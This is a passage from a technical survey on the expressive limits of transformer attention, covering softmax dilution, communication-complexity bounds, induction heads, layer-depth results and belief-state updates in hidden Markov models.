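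A unique-hard attention head can detect whether a bit string contains a zero by scoring zeros above ones, so that it attends to a zero if there is one. However, it cannot average over positions. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proves that for any transformer with this kind of attention, one can fix a small fraction of the input symbols so that the output depends on only a constant number of the rest. Such a transformer therefore cannot compute majority, which is whether most of the bits are ones. If we fix a tenth of the bits, the other nine tenths can still produce either answer, and no constant number of them determines it. Average-hard attention can compute majority because it averages over all positions when their scores tie.

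Softmax can approximate hard attention if the top score exceeds the others by a large enough gap. If the gap is at least $\gamma$, every other position has a weight of at most $e^{-\gamma}$, and their total weight is less than $n e^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of positions. With 1,000 positions, keeping this total below 0.01 requires a gap of $\ln(100{,}000) \approx 11.5$. If the gap is smaller, the model can divide all scores by a temperature $\tau$ below one to widen it to $\gamma/\tau$.

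Yang and colleagues extend this to whole transformers with average-hard attention, where errors from one layer feed into the next. They show that a softmax transformer with the same weights can approximate the original if its inverse temperature is of order

$$\frac{1}{\tau} \;\sim\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{n\, x_{\max}}{\gamma} ,$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the largest entry in the input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). The hidden constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. In published constructions the lead usually shrinks with length, as $1/n^k$ for a small $k$, so the scores have to grow by a factor of about $n^k \log n$. When the intermediate results are yes-or-no values, an MLP can also round them to exactly 0 or 1 after each layer, which stops the errors from building up.

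### Dilution

What happens if the scores cannot grow? If all $n$ scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the numerator of the softmax is at most $e^{B}$ and the denominator is at least $n e^{-B}$. No position can therefore get a weight above

$$\frac{e^{B}}{n\,e^{-B}} = \frac{e^{2B}}{n} .$$

The table shows this limit for $B = 2$. The last column shows how much higher one score must be than the others, if the others are all equal, for its position to get half the weight.

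| Positions | Limit on any weight, $B = 2$ | Lead needed for a weight of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0055 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.00055 | 11.5 |

The limit falls in inverse proportion to the sequence length, but the score lead needed to keep half the attention weight grows only with the logarithm of the length. A modest increase in the lead can therefore offset a large increase in length.

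Hahn uses dilution to prove a limit on the whole network. If one symbol in a long input changes, at some position $i$ other than the last, the vector at position $i$ may change a lot. But every other position attends to $i$ with a weight of order $1/n$, so each head's output there changes by order $1/n$. The attention weights also shift, but only by order $1/n$ in total, and the MLP magnifies the change by at most a constant factor. In the next layer, the large change at $i$ again gets a weight of order $1/n$, and the changes everywhere else are already of order $1/n$, so the change at each position other than $i$ stays of order $1/n$. After any fixed number of layers, the vector that determines the answer has changed by order $1/n$.

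In the search for a single zero in a string of ones, changing one symbol flips the correct answer but barely changes the network's output. The network's confidence in either answer must therefore approach 50% as the string gets longer. The same applies to parity. The network may still get the right answer by a margin that shrinks as $1/n$, as in the majority construction. Yang and colleagues point out that such margins make it difficult to combine components, because a later part of the network that needs a clear 0 or 1 receives one of two nearly identical numbers instead.

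The argument assumes that the network uses softmax, that its parameters do not depend on the input length, that the vectors encoding position stay within a fixed size, and that the operations at each position are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that they magnify any change by at most a fixed factor. Dropping any of the last three assumptions can avoid the limitation. The look-up above works at every length because its keys contain $j^2$, which grows without bound. Layer normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$ can magnify arbitrarily small differences. A model can also multiply its scores by $\ln n$. If the zero's original score leads by 2, each of the other positions then gets a weight of at most $n^{-2}$, so their total weight is less than $1/n$. Yang and colleagues cite two sets of experiments in which scaling scores with $\log n$ helped models handle inputs longer than those in training.

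Standard models without this scaling largely fit Hahn's assumptions. Normalisation limits the length of each vector, and rotary encoding only rotates queries and keys, so a trained model's attention scores have a maximum. However, that maximum may be high, and Hahn's result is asymptotic. For any input length, some transformer solves these tasks perfectly up to that length. Hahn therefore warns that the result may not be conclusive evidence about real language systems.

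Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, gave Google's open Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores in each head. This spread corresponds to $2B$ in the formula above. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the average spread was 5.69 and the largest was 14.78. A head with the average spread can give no position more than 7% of its weight at 4,000 tokens, or 0.3% at 100,000. For the head with the largest spread, the formula imposes no limit until about 2.6 million tokens. These measurements suggest that dilution seriously limits typical heads in this model, but not necessarily its sharpest ones.

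Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with a single head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The sets used in training had at most 16 items.

| Items | Accuracy | With adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

On larger sets, the attention pattern spread out towards uniform, as the theory predicts. In the last column, the researchers lowered the temperature without retraining, by an amount that depended on how spread out the pattern was. The gain was small, so dilution may not explain the whole decline. The researchers drew items from the same distribution at every size, so the largest items in a big set are probably closer together and harder to rank. If the head gives the highest score to the wrong item, lowering the temperature only puts more weight on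 that item. The method did better when it was used in fine-tuning Gemma 2B on 30 classic algorithms, improving accuracy on nearly all of them.

### How many bits can one layer carry?

The second kind of limit applies even if scores can be as large as we like. It comes from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something when each has only part of the input. Suppose the two parties, Alice and Bob, both know all the weights of a one-layer transformer. They can compute its output at position $i$ as follows.

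1. They split the other positions between them. Both know the token at position $i$, so both can compute its query in every head.
2. For each head, Alice adds up her part of the numerator, $\sum_j e^{s_{ij}} v_j$, and her part of the denominator, $\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}$.
3. She sends both to Bob. The numerator is a vector of $d_h$ numbers and the denominator is one number. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, her message has $H(d_h + 1)p$ bits.
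4. Bob adds his own parts, divides, and computes the rest of the layer.

The length of the message does not depend on how many tokens Alice holds. If a task provably requires a longer message, no choice of weights lets a layer of this size perform it. This holds however powerful the MLPs before and after the attention are, because each works on one position and needs no communication. The argument fails for a second layer because Alice's vectors there already depend on Bob's tokens.

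For a layer with the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b and 16 bits per number, Alice's message is $64 \times 65 \times 16 = 66{,}560$ bits, or about 8 kilobytes.

### Pairs and triples

Sanford and colleagues use this argument to separate two similar tasks. The input is a list of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$. In the pair task, each position must report whether its number and another number in the list add up to a multiple of $M$. In the triple task, it must report whether its number and two others do.

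One head of width 3 solves the pair task. For a number $x$, the query and key are

$$q = c\,\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{M},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{M},\; 1\big), \qquad k = \big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{M},\; -\sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{M},\; 0\big),$$

so the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $c\cos(2\pi(x_i + x_j)/M)$. This reaches its maximum, $c$, exactly when the two numbers match. An extra blank token with key $(0, 0, 1)$ also gets the score $c$ from every position. Its value is 0, and the value of every real token is 1. If there is no match, nearly all the weight goes to the blank token and the output is close to 0. With $\beta$ matches it is close to $\beta/(\beta+1)$, which is at least ½, and an MLP can tell the two cases apart. The closest non-match has a score only slightly below $c$, so the construction sets $c$ to $M^2 \log(6n)$. It avoids dilution by letting scores grow with length.

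The triple task is hard because some of its inputs encode a problem called set disjointness. In this problem, Alice and Bob each have a string of bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same position. In 1979, Andrew Yao proved that a protocol without randomness needs at least as many bits of communication as there are bits in each string.

Suppose $M = 100$, Alice has the bits 0, 1, 1 and Bob has 1, 0, 1. They label the three positions 2, 3 and 4. For each 1, Alice writes the label and Bob writes 100 minus the label. For each 0, both write the number 1. Alice's numbers are 1, 3, 4 and Bob's are 98, 1, 96. They put a 0 in front of these numbers. This 0 belongs to a triple that sums to a multiple of 100 only if the two strings share a 1, as they do at label 4, where $0 + 4 + 96 = 100$. A layer that solves the triple task would therefore solve set disjointness.

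Such a layer must be large, with heads × width × precision at least of order $n/\log\log n$ in the version of the protocol that Sanford and colleagues use. The bound does not apply to the pair task because the destination already holds one of the two numbers, so Alice needs only one bit to report whether she has the other. In the triple task, the layer has to compare two sources with each other, but each attention score compares only a source with the destination.

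Two layers can handle the inputs in this proof. The first looks for each number's partner, and the second checks whether any partner was found. For the full triple task, Sanford and colleagues conjecture that even several layers are not enough unless they grow substantially with $n$. A modified attention that scores pairs of sources solves the task with one head of width 5, though it computes $n^2$ scores for each position. Sanford and colleagues also suspect that language rarely requires pure triple matching. A model can link a subject, verb and object by first finding a pair and then adding the third word, or by relying on the three words being close together.

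### Composing two functions

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies the same method to a task closer to ordinary language. A prompt lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen"), then people's professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. The layer must answer at the position of "John" in the question.

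The proof has three parties. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier knows that the question is about John. Grace can send Xavier as much as she likes, so he learns that John's mother is Helen. Faye also knows that the question is about John, but she doesn't know who his mother is, so she has to send enough for Xavier to work out the profession of anyone on her list. With $n$ people and $n$ possible professions there are $n^n$ such lists, and telling them apart takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. Her part of the attention sums has only $H(d_h+1)p$ bits. If this is less than $n \log_2 n$, the layer must get some questions wrong.

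For a layer with the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b, this happens with about 5,400 people or more. Peng and colleagues also bound the error rate for randomly chosen functions. If the message is $R$ bits too short, the layer errs with probability at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$. With 10,000 people, our example layer would be wrong at least 17% of the time. The bound never exceeds one third, and it does not apply below about 5,400 people, so it cannot explain errors on prompts with a handful of facts.

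This result is consistent with the look-up construction. Both involve fetching an item from a list, but in the look-up construction the reading position already contains the information that identifies the item. At "John", the layer can look up John's mother, but it cannot yet form a query for Helen. Peng and colleagues note that the proof does not require composition. After a long list of birthplaces, one layer cannot answer "where was Einstein born?" if the answer has to appear at the last token, because that position does not yet contain "Einstein". Such tasks need one transfer of information to form the query and another to use it. So does the induction task, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it.

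All these communication bounds for one layer rest on no unproved conjecture. They do require limited precision, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode Alice's entire input. The dilution results are also theorems, under the assumptions listed above. A separate result by Peng and colleagues, which covers any fixed number of layers, does depend on a conjecture. It states that transformers cannot solve certain problems, such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a start to a goal, unless the complexity classes L and NL are equal. Most researchers believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

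### Running time

If the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, then in some settings no algorithm can compute attention over $n$ tokens much faster than the usual $n^2$ time, as Alman and Song (2023) and later researchers showed. The $k$-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to $m$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most $k$ of the variables. SETH is the conjecture that for large $k$, no algorithm solves this problem much faster than trying all $2^m$ assignments.

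SETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves $k$-SAT for every fixed $k$ in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another fast algorithm for $k = 3$. Both results have computer-checked proofs. As Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the consequences of SETH may still be true, but they need another justification.

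The attention bounds can be based on a different assumption, the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide, given two sets of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones, each vector with about $\log n$ entries, whether some vector in the first set and some vector in the second have no position where both are 1. The conjecture is that this takes roughly $n^2$ time. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) explains that the proofs of the attention bounds go through this problem, so the bounds follow directly from the conjecture and still hold after the refutation of SETH.

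The conjecture still stood in November 2026, but it had lost its main support, which was that SETH implied it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two of the best-known related conjectures, one of which said that finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero takes roughly quadratic time. Their algorithm takes $O(n^{1.9992})$. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives a version of the orthogonal vectors conjecture from a new, unproved assumption. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) offers evidence from constant-depth circuits, but that evidence also covers the hyperclique problem, for which *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes the corresponding conjecture. The quadratic bounds for attention are therefore plausible but less secure than they seemed before October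 2026. The triple task resembles the problem of three numbers that sum to zero, but its bound is unaffected because it limits how much information a layer can carry, not how fast an algorithm can run.

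## What do several layers add?

A second attention layer reads residual streams that the first layer has already changed. The information a position receives in the first layer can affect which positions it attends to in the second, and the position can also pass that information on to later positions.

### How two heads combine

Take one head in layer 1 and one in layer 2, and leave out normalisation, the MLPs and all other heads. After layer 1, the stream at position $j$ is

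$$x_j' = x_j + \sum_{m \le j} A^{(1)}_{jm}\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_m .$$

The layer-2 head computes its queries, keys and values from these vectors. Elhage and colleagues call the interaction between the two heads Q-composition, K-composition or V-composition, depending on whether the earlier head's output changes the queries, keys or values.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head reads. If we substitute $x'$ into its score and drop the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, we get

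$$\underbrace{x_i^{\top} W^{(2)}_{QK}\, x_j}_{\text{no composition}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_m A^{(1)}_{jm}\; x_i^{\top} W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_m}_{\text{K-composition}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_m A^{(1)}_{im}\; \big(W^{(1)}_{OV} x_m\big)^{\top} W^{(2)}_{QK}\, x_j}_{\text{Q-composition}} \;+\; \text{a term with both} .$$

The K-composition term compares the destination with the information that layer 1 attention moved to the source, and the Q-composition term compares the source with the information it moved to the destination. The score can therefore depend on a token at a third position $m$, unlike a score in the first layer.

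V-composition changes what the later head sends. The part of its output that passed through the earlier head is

$$\sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\, W^{(2)}_{OV} \sum_m A^{(1)}_{jm}\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_m \;=\; \sum_m \big(A^{(2)}A^{(1)}\big)_{im}\; W^{(2)}_{OV} W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_m .$$

When a head moves the output of a head in an earlier layer, the combined operation has exactly the form of a single head with attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and OV matrix $W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends to the token two back. Elhage and colleagues often see heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already supply the information from two tokens back. gpt-oss-120b has about 2.6 million pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair forms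 a virtual head.

To measure composition, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the later head's matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors. In a small attention-only model with two layers, they found only K-composition, between one head in the first layer and several in the second. They later reported a bug in the software used for this comparison, but a separate test supports the finding that V-composition was insignificant. With the attention patterns frozen, removing only the paths that pass through two heads in turn, called virtual heads, barely changed the loss. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

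### Induction heads

Several heads in the second layer were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "A B … A", an induction head raises the probability of B.

Suppose the input is a start token followed by A, B, C, A. A head in layer 1 attends to the previous position and copies the token there into directions of the residual stream that the embeddings don't use. Every position now carries its own token and a mark for its predecessor. In layer 2, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the token there, A, and compares it with the marks. Suppose a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0.

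| Position | Token | Mark from layer 1 | Score from position 5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The head reads almost only from position 3. Its OV circuit copies the token there, B, in a form that the unembedding turns into a high score for B. The head attends to position 3 through K-composition. With $A^{(1)}_{j,j-1} = 1$, the K-composition term above becomes $x_i^{\top} W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_{j-1}$, which is large when the token before the source matches the token at the destination.

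In a longer input, the match needs a higher score to keep the same share of the attention, because more positions compete for it. If several earlier copies of A were followed by different tokens, the head would average over those tokens, unless its scores also favoured recent positions. If there is no earlier copy, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues observed attend to the start token and do nothing.

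A model can also build an induction head with Q-composition if the residual stream contains position vectors. An earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position to the current token, and a later head attends to the position after that A. Rotary encoding puts no position vectors in the stream, so models that rely on it can't build an induction head this way.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which token usually follows which are no help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. The weights also supported the account, since the relevant QK and OV matrices had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of matrices that match and copy tokens.

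### How much induction heads matter in language models

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads drive in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), the initial evidence came from attention-only models with one to three layers. The models became better at using context as induction heads formed during training. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th, and the difference shrank when they removed induction heads.

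Yin and Steinhardt ran a harder test of the proposal in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The two groups hardly overlap, and in seven of the models no head ranked in the top 2% on both measures. But scores on the two measures are correlated, so removing induction heads also tends to remove heads that partly act as function-vector heads.

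The researchers therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then removed function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it substantially. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. Much of the disagreement thus comes from calling two different measurements "in-context learning".

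Induction heads may still help function-vector heads form. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later. They saw no heads change in the opposite direction.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split at 3 billion parameters. They compared an ordinary model, a grown model that started training with four layers and gained more by duplication, and a looped model that applies a block of eight layers twice. When they removed 9% of the heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off at later positions in the text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. Late in a 4,096-token text, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary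 one. Of the 12 strongest induction heads in the grown model, ten descended from two heads in the original four layers. How strongly a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how it got its depth.

Even simple copying depends on MLPs as well as attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, with scores of 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the strongest head impaired copying from the context. In Pythia-70M, however, removing the MLP in the same layer reduced the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for removing the head.

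Induction heads can also depend on other heads besides a previous-token head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studies sequences in which a hidden context determines which token follows which. Some heads, which the paper calls context-matching heads, carry information about that context. Switching them off made the induction heads worse at learning where to attend, and it harmed the model's predictions much more than switching off the same number of random heads.

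### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a single layer could do the same job only if its size grew in proportion to the input's length. In their version of the task, each position must output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of its own token.

The proof uses the communication argument for one layer. Alice has $k$ bits $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$ and wants to know $f_{i^*}$. If only Alice may send a message, it must have at least $k$ bits, because she doesn't know which bit he needs. They now build the input

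$$e_1,\, f_1,\, e_2,\, f_2,\, \dots,\, e_k,\, f_k,\, ?$$

where Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the input is 0, 1, ?, 0, 0, 1, ?. The only earlier question mark stands before Alice's second bit, so the correct output at the end is 0, which is the bit Bob wants.

For one layer, the length of Alice's message is of order heads × width × precision, so this product must be at least of order $k$, and hence at least of order $n$. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, constant width and $O(\log n)$ bits of precision, if the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols. The proof doesn't extend to two layers because the first layer marks each of Alice's $f_i$ with the $e_i$ before it, which belongs to Bob.

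A layer with the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b has a message of 66,560 bits, so this three-symbol version rules out a solution only for inputs longer than about 133,000 tokens, slightly more than the model's maximum. If each $f_i$ can instead be almost any of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary, it carries 17.6 bits, and the limit drops to about 7,600 tokens.

The same division between one and two layers seems to appear in training. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), who could train two-layer models on an induction task but had difficulty with one-layer models. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove a result about learning. Their input lists the edges of a directed graph with $N$ vertices, and the model writes out a depth-first search, which follows edges until it gets stuck and then backs up. On dense graphs, one layer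 needs a size of order $N^2$ (again heads × width × precision) even to output the only vertex that a given vertex points to. Two layers can carry out the whole search with size $O(N \log N)$. The first layer again copies each token to the next position, so the token at the end of each edge also records where the edge starts.

Ma and Sojoudi then prove that gradient-based training on a suitable set of graphs leads a two-layer model to perform this kind of search, and that the trained model also handles unseen graphs. They checked all their theorems in Lean. The learning result assumes carefully chosen, symmetric training data and an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent, so it doesn't show that training usually produces this mechanism.

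### Following a chain of links

An induction head follows one link, from a token to the token that came right after its earlier copy. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* extends the task to $k$ links. For a position $i$, let $\text{find}(i)$ be the latest position $j \le i$ such that the token at $j-1$ matches the token at $i$. The task is to apply $\text{find}$ $k$ times, starting from $i$, and output the token at the final position.

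In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last token is "a". The most recent earlier "a" is at position 6, so one link leads to the "b" at position 7. The most recent "b" before position 7 is at position 4, so a second link leads to the "c" at position 5. There is no third link, because no "c" comes before position 5.

The obvious method follows one link per layer and needs $k + 1$ layers, including one to mark predecessors. The paper proves that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough, with one head per layer and constant width. This is possible because all positions are updated in parallel. Once every position stores a pointer to where its own link leads, it can attend to that position and copy the pointer stored there, which gives it a pointer that covers two links. The next layer can then join two such pointers into one that covers four.

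For example, with $k = 8$, the links might lead from position 900 to 810, 700, 640, 500, 420, 300, 210 and finally 90. The table lists the pointers that three of these positions hold after each layer.

| After layer | Links covered | Pointer at 900 | Pointer at 700 | Pointer at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (predecessors marked) | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 810 | 640 | 420 |
| 3 | 2 | 700 | 500 | 300 |
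| 4 | 4 | 500 | 300 | 90 |
| 5 | 8 | 90 | – | – |

In layer 4, position 900 reads from position 700 and finds a pointer to position 500. In layer 5, it reads from position 500 and finds a pointer to position 90. One head can perform each of these look-ups by position number. The model therefore needs five layers instead of nine, and each further layer doubles the number of links it can follow. The same grouping works for products of state updates.

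Trained models reached almost exactly this threshold. The researchers trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, with $k$ ranging from 0 to 16. Four layers handled up to 4 links, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16. This is good evidence that training can find a logarithmic-depth solution, at least for small models trained extensively on this one task.

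If a conjecture from distributed computing holds, no transformer of modest size can do much better. The conjecture is that machines with limited memory need a number of communication rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$ nodes. It implies that following $k$ links takes on the order of $\log k$ layers when $k$ grows as a suitable power of the input length. The shortcut also depends on full attention. The paper proves, without assuming any conjecture, that a small model needs at least $k$ layers if every layer restricts each position to a local window and a sparse set of global positions.

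Doubling also appears in graph search. Ma and Sojoudi construct models with $k \ge 3$ layers that can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead when choosing a branch, or 3 steps with four layers and 9 with six. They note that a longer look-ahead does not by itself guarantee a shorter search.

In some constructions, each layer adds only one level of structure. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues build a transformer for grammars whose parse trees have a fixed depth in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026). The transformer assembles phrases from the bottom up, and its number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar. This is an upper limit on the number of layers needed, so a shallower model might also work.

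### A task on which doubling fails

Doubling works when every position can find its own link without help from later tokens. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a task in which a decoder's positions cannot do this. For example, a prompt might list where each person lived in each year, then everyone's mother, then give the name "John" and end with "1998". The model has to output where John's mother lived in 1998. The causal mask prevents every position in the lists from using the year, so none of them can prepare the final look-up.

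The general task has $L$ steps. It consists of a starting value $z_0$, functions $z_1, \dots, z_L$ in the form of tables, and a query $w = (w_1, \dots, w_{L-1})$. The model has to compute

$$i_0 = z_0, \qquad i_1 = z_1(i_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell) \quad \text{for } \ell = 1, \dots, L-1,$$

and output $i_L$. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, from $z_L$ down to $z_1$, with one token per entry. Then come $z_0$ and, in a single last token, all of $w$. In the example, $L = 2$, $z_0$ is John, $z_1$ is the list of mothers, $w_1$ is 1998 and $z_2$ is the list of homes.

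Chen and colleagues prove that a decoder with $L$ layers cannot solve this task if

$$H\,d_h\,p \;\le\; n^{\,2^{-4L}} ,$$

where $p$ is the number of bits of precision. The tables must be large, and their sizes are powers of $K = (H d_h p L)^8 \cdot 8^{2L^2}$. The result holds for any constant $L$, and even for an $L$ that grows about as slowly as $\log\log n$. It was the first limit on decoders with several layers that rests on no unproved conjecture.

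A transformer with $L + 1$ layers can do the task using a constant number of heads, a width polynomial in $\log n$, and $O(\log n)$ bits. The last position reads $z_0$ in the first layer and performs one look-up in each of the others. Removing one layer therefore raises the required size from a power of $\log n$ to a power of $n$.

The proof gives each table to a separate player and treats each layer as one round of messages. A player can receive messages only from players whose tables come earlier in the prompt, and it receives at most $2Hd_hp$ bits for each token it holds. Chen and colleagues construct, round by round, a large collection of possible tables that all produce the same messages for the players later in the prompt. After $L$ rounds, the last player has received identical messages for two versions of $z_L$ that require different answers, so at least one of its answers is wrong.

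These limits apply only to extremely long prompts. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. With the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b and 16 bits per number, $H d_h p$ is $2^{16}$. The theorem would apply to a two-layer model of this width only for prompts of at least $2^{4096}$ tokens. The result shows that, in principle, replacing a missing layer takes a large increase in width, but it doesn't explain errors on any real prompt.

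An encoder, which has no causal mask, can solve the task with $O(\log L)$ layers, because every position can read $w$ first and the doubling trick works again. Proving comparable limits for encoders would be much harder. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that such a proof would also establish new limits on constant-depth circuits, for which the known techniques fail.

*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to a more general function. A quantum circuit with depth of order $\log\log n$, followed by a single AND gate, can compute this function, whereas a constant-depth decoder needs a size that grows as a power of $n$. This size bound is polynomially weaker than the one by Chen and colleagues.

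*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) covers models that mix full attention with linear attention, a variant that omits the softmax and takes less compute. A model with $L - 1$ full layers cannot perform the $L$-step task on some prompts of length at most $(H d_h p)^{4 \cdot 16^L}$, even if $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers follow each full layer.

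## Do transformers represent beliefs about the process that generates their input?

A look-up works when an earlier token holds the answer, but in many sequences no single token does. For example, someone who learns only whether a colleague carried an umbrella each day can still estimate the weather by combining many weak clues. Hidden Markov models formalize this situation, so researchers can calculate what an ideal predictor would believe after every token and then look for that belief inside a transformer.

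### Hidden Markov models and the exact update

A hidden Markov model has a set of states that the observer never sees. At each step it moves at random to a next state, which may be the same one, and emits a token. One matrix $T^{(z)}$ for each token $z$ describes the process. The entry $T^{(z)}_{s s'}$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $s$, emits $z$ and moves to state $s'$.

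The observer's belief state is a row vector $\eta$ with one probability for each hidden state. After token $z$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator gives, for each state, the probability that the process emitted $z$ and ended up there. The denominator is the total of these numbers, which is also the probability that the observer had given to $z$ beforehand. Dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it is exact. Since the division only rescales, one can also multiply the matrices for a whole sequence first and divide once at the end.

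### A worked example: Mess3

Most of the experiments use a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, explain its two parameters. The process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, and each state emits its own token with probability $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the process stays where it is 70% of the time, and the state it arrives in emits each of the two "wrong" tokens with probability 0.2. If we number states and tokens 0, 1 and 2, the general form in Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, gives

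$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0.03 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.14 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.03 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The top left entry, for example, is $0.7 \times 0.6$. The other two matrices have the same pattern with the states relabelled.

Before any token, all three states are equally likely. Multiplying $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ by $T^{(0)}$ gives $(0.2,\ 0.067,\ 0.067)$, and dividing by the sum, $\tfrac13$, gives the belief after one token 0, $(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2)$. Multiplying this belief by $T^{(0)}$ gives $(0.288,\ 0.052,\ 0.052)$, and dividing by the sum, 0.392, gives the belief after a second 0, about $(0.735,\ 0.133,\ 0.133)$.

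| Tokens so far | Belief in states 0, 1, 2 | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.392 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.422 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.433 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.329 |
| 1, 0 | 0.513, 0.316, 0.171 | 0.373 |
| 0 without end | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.440 |

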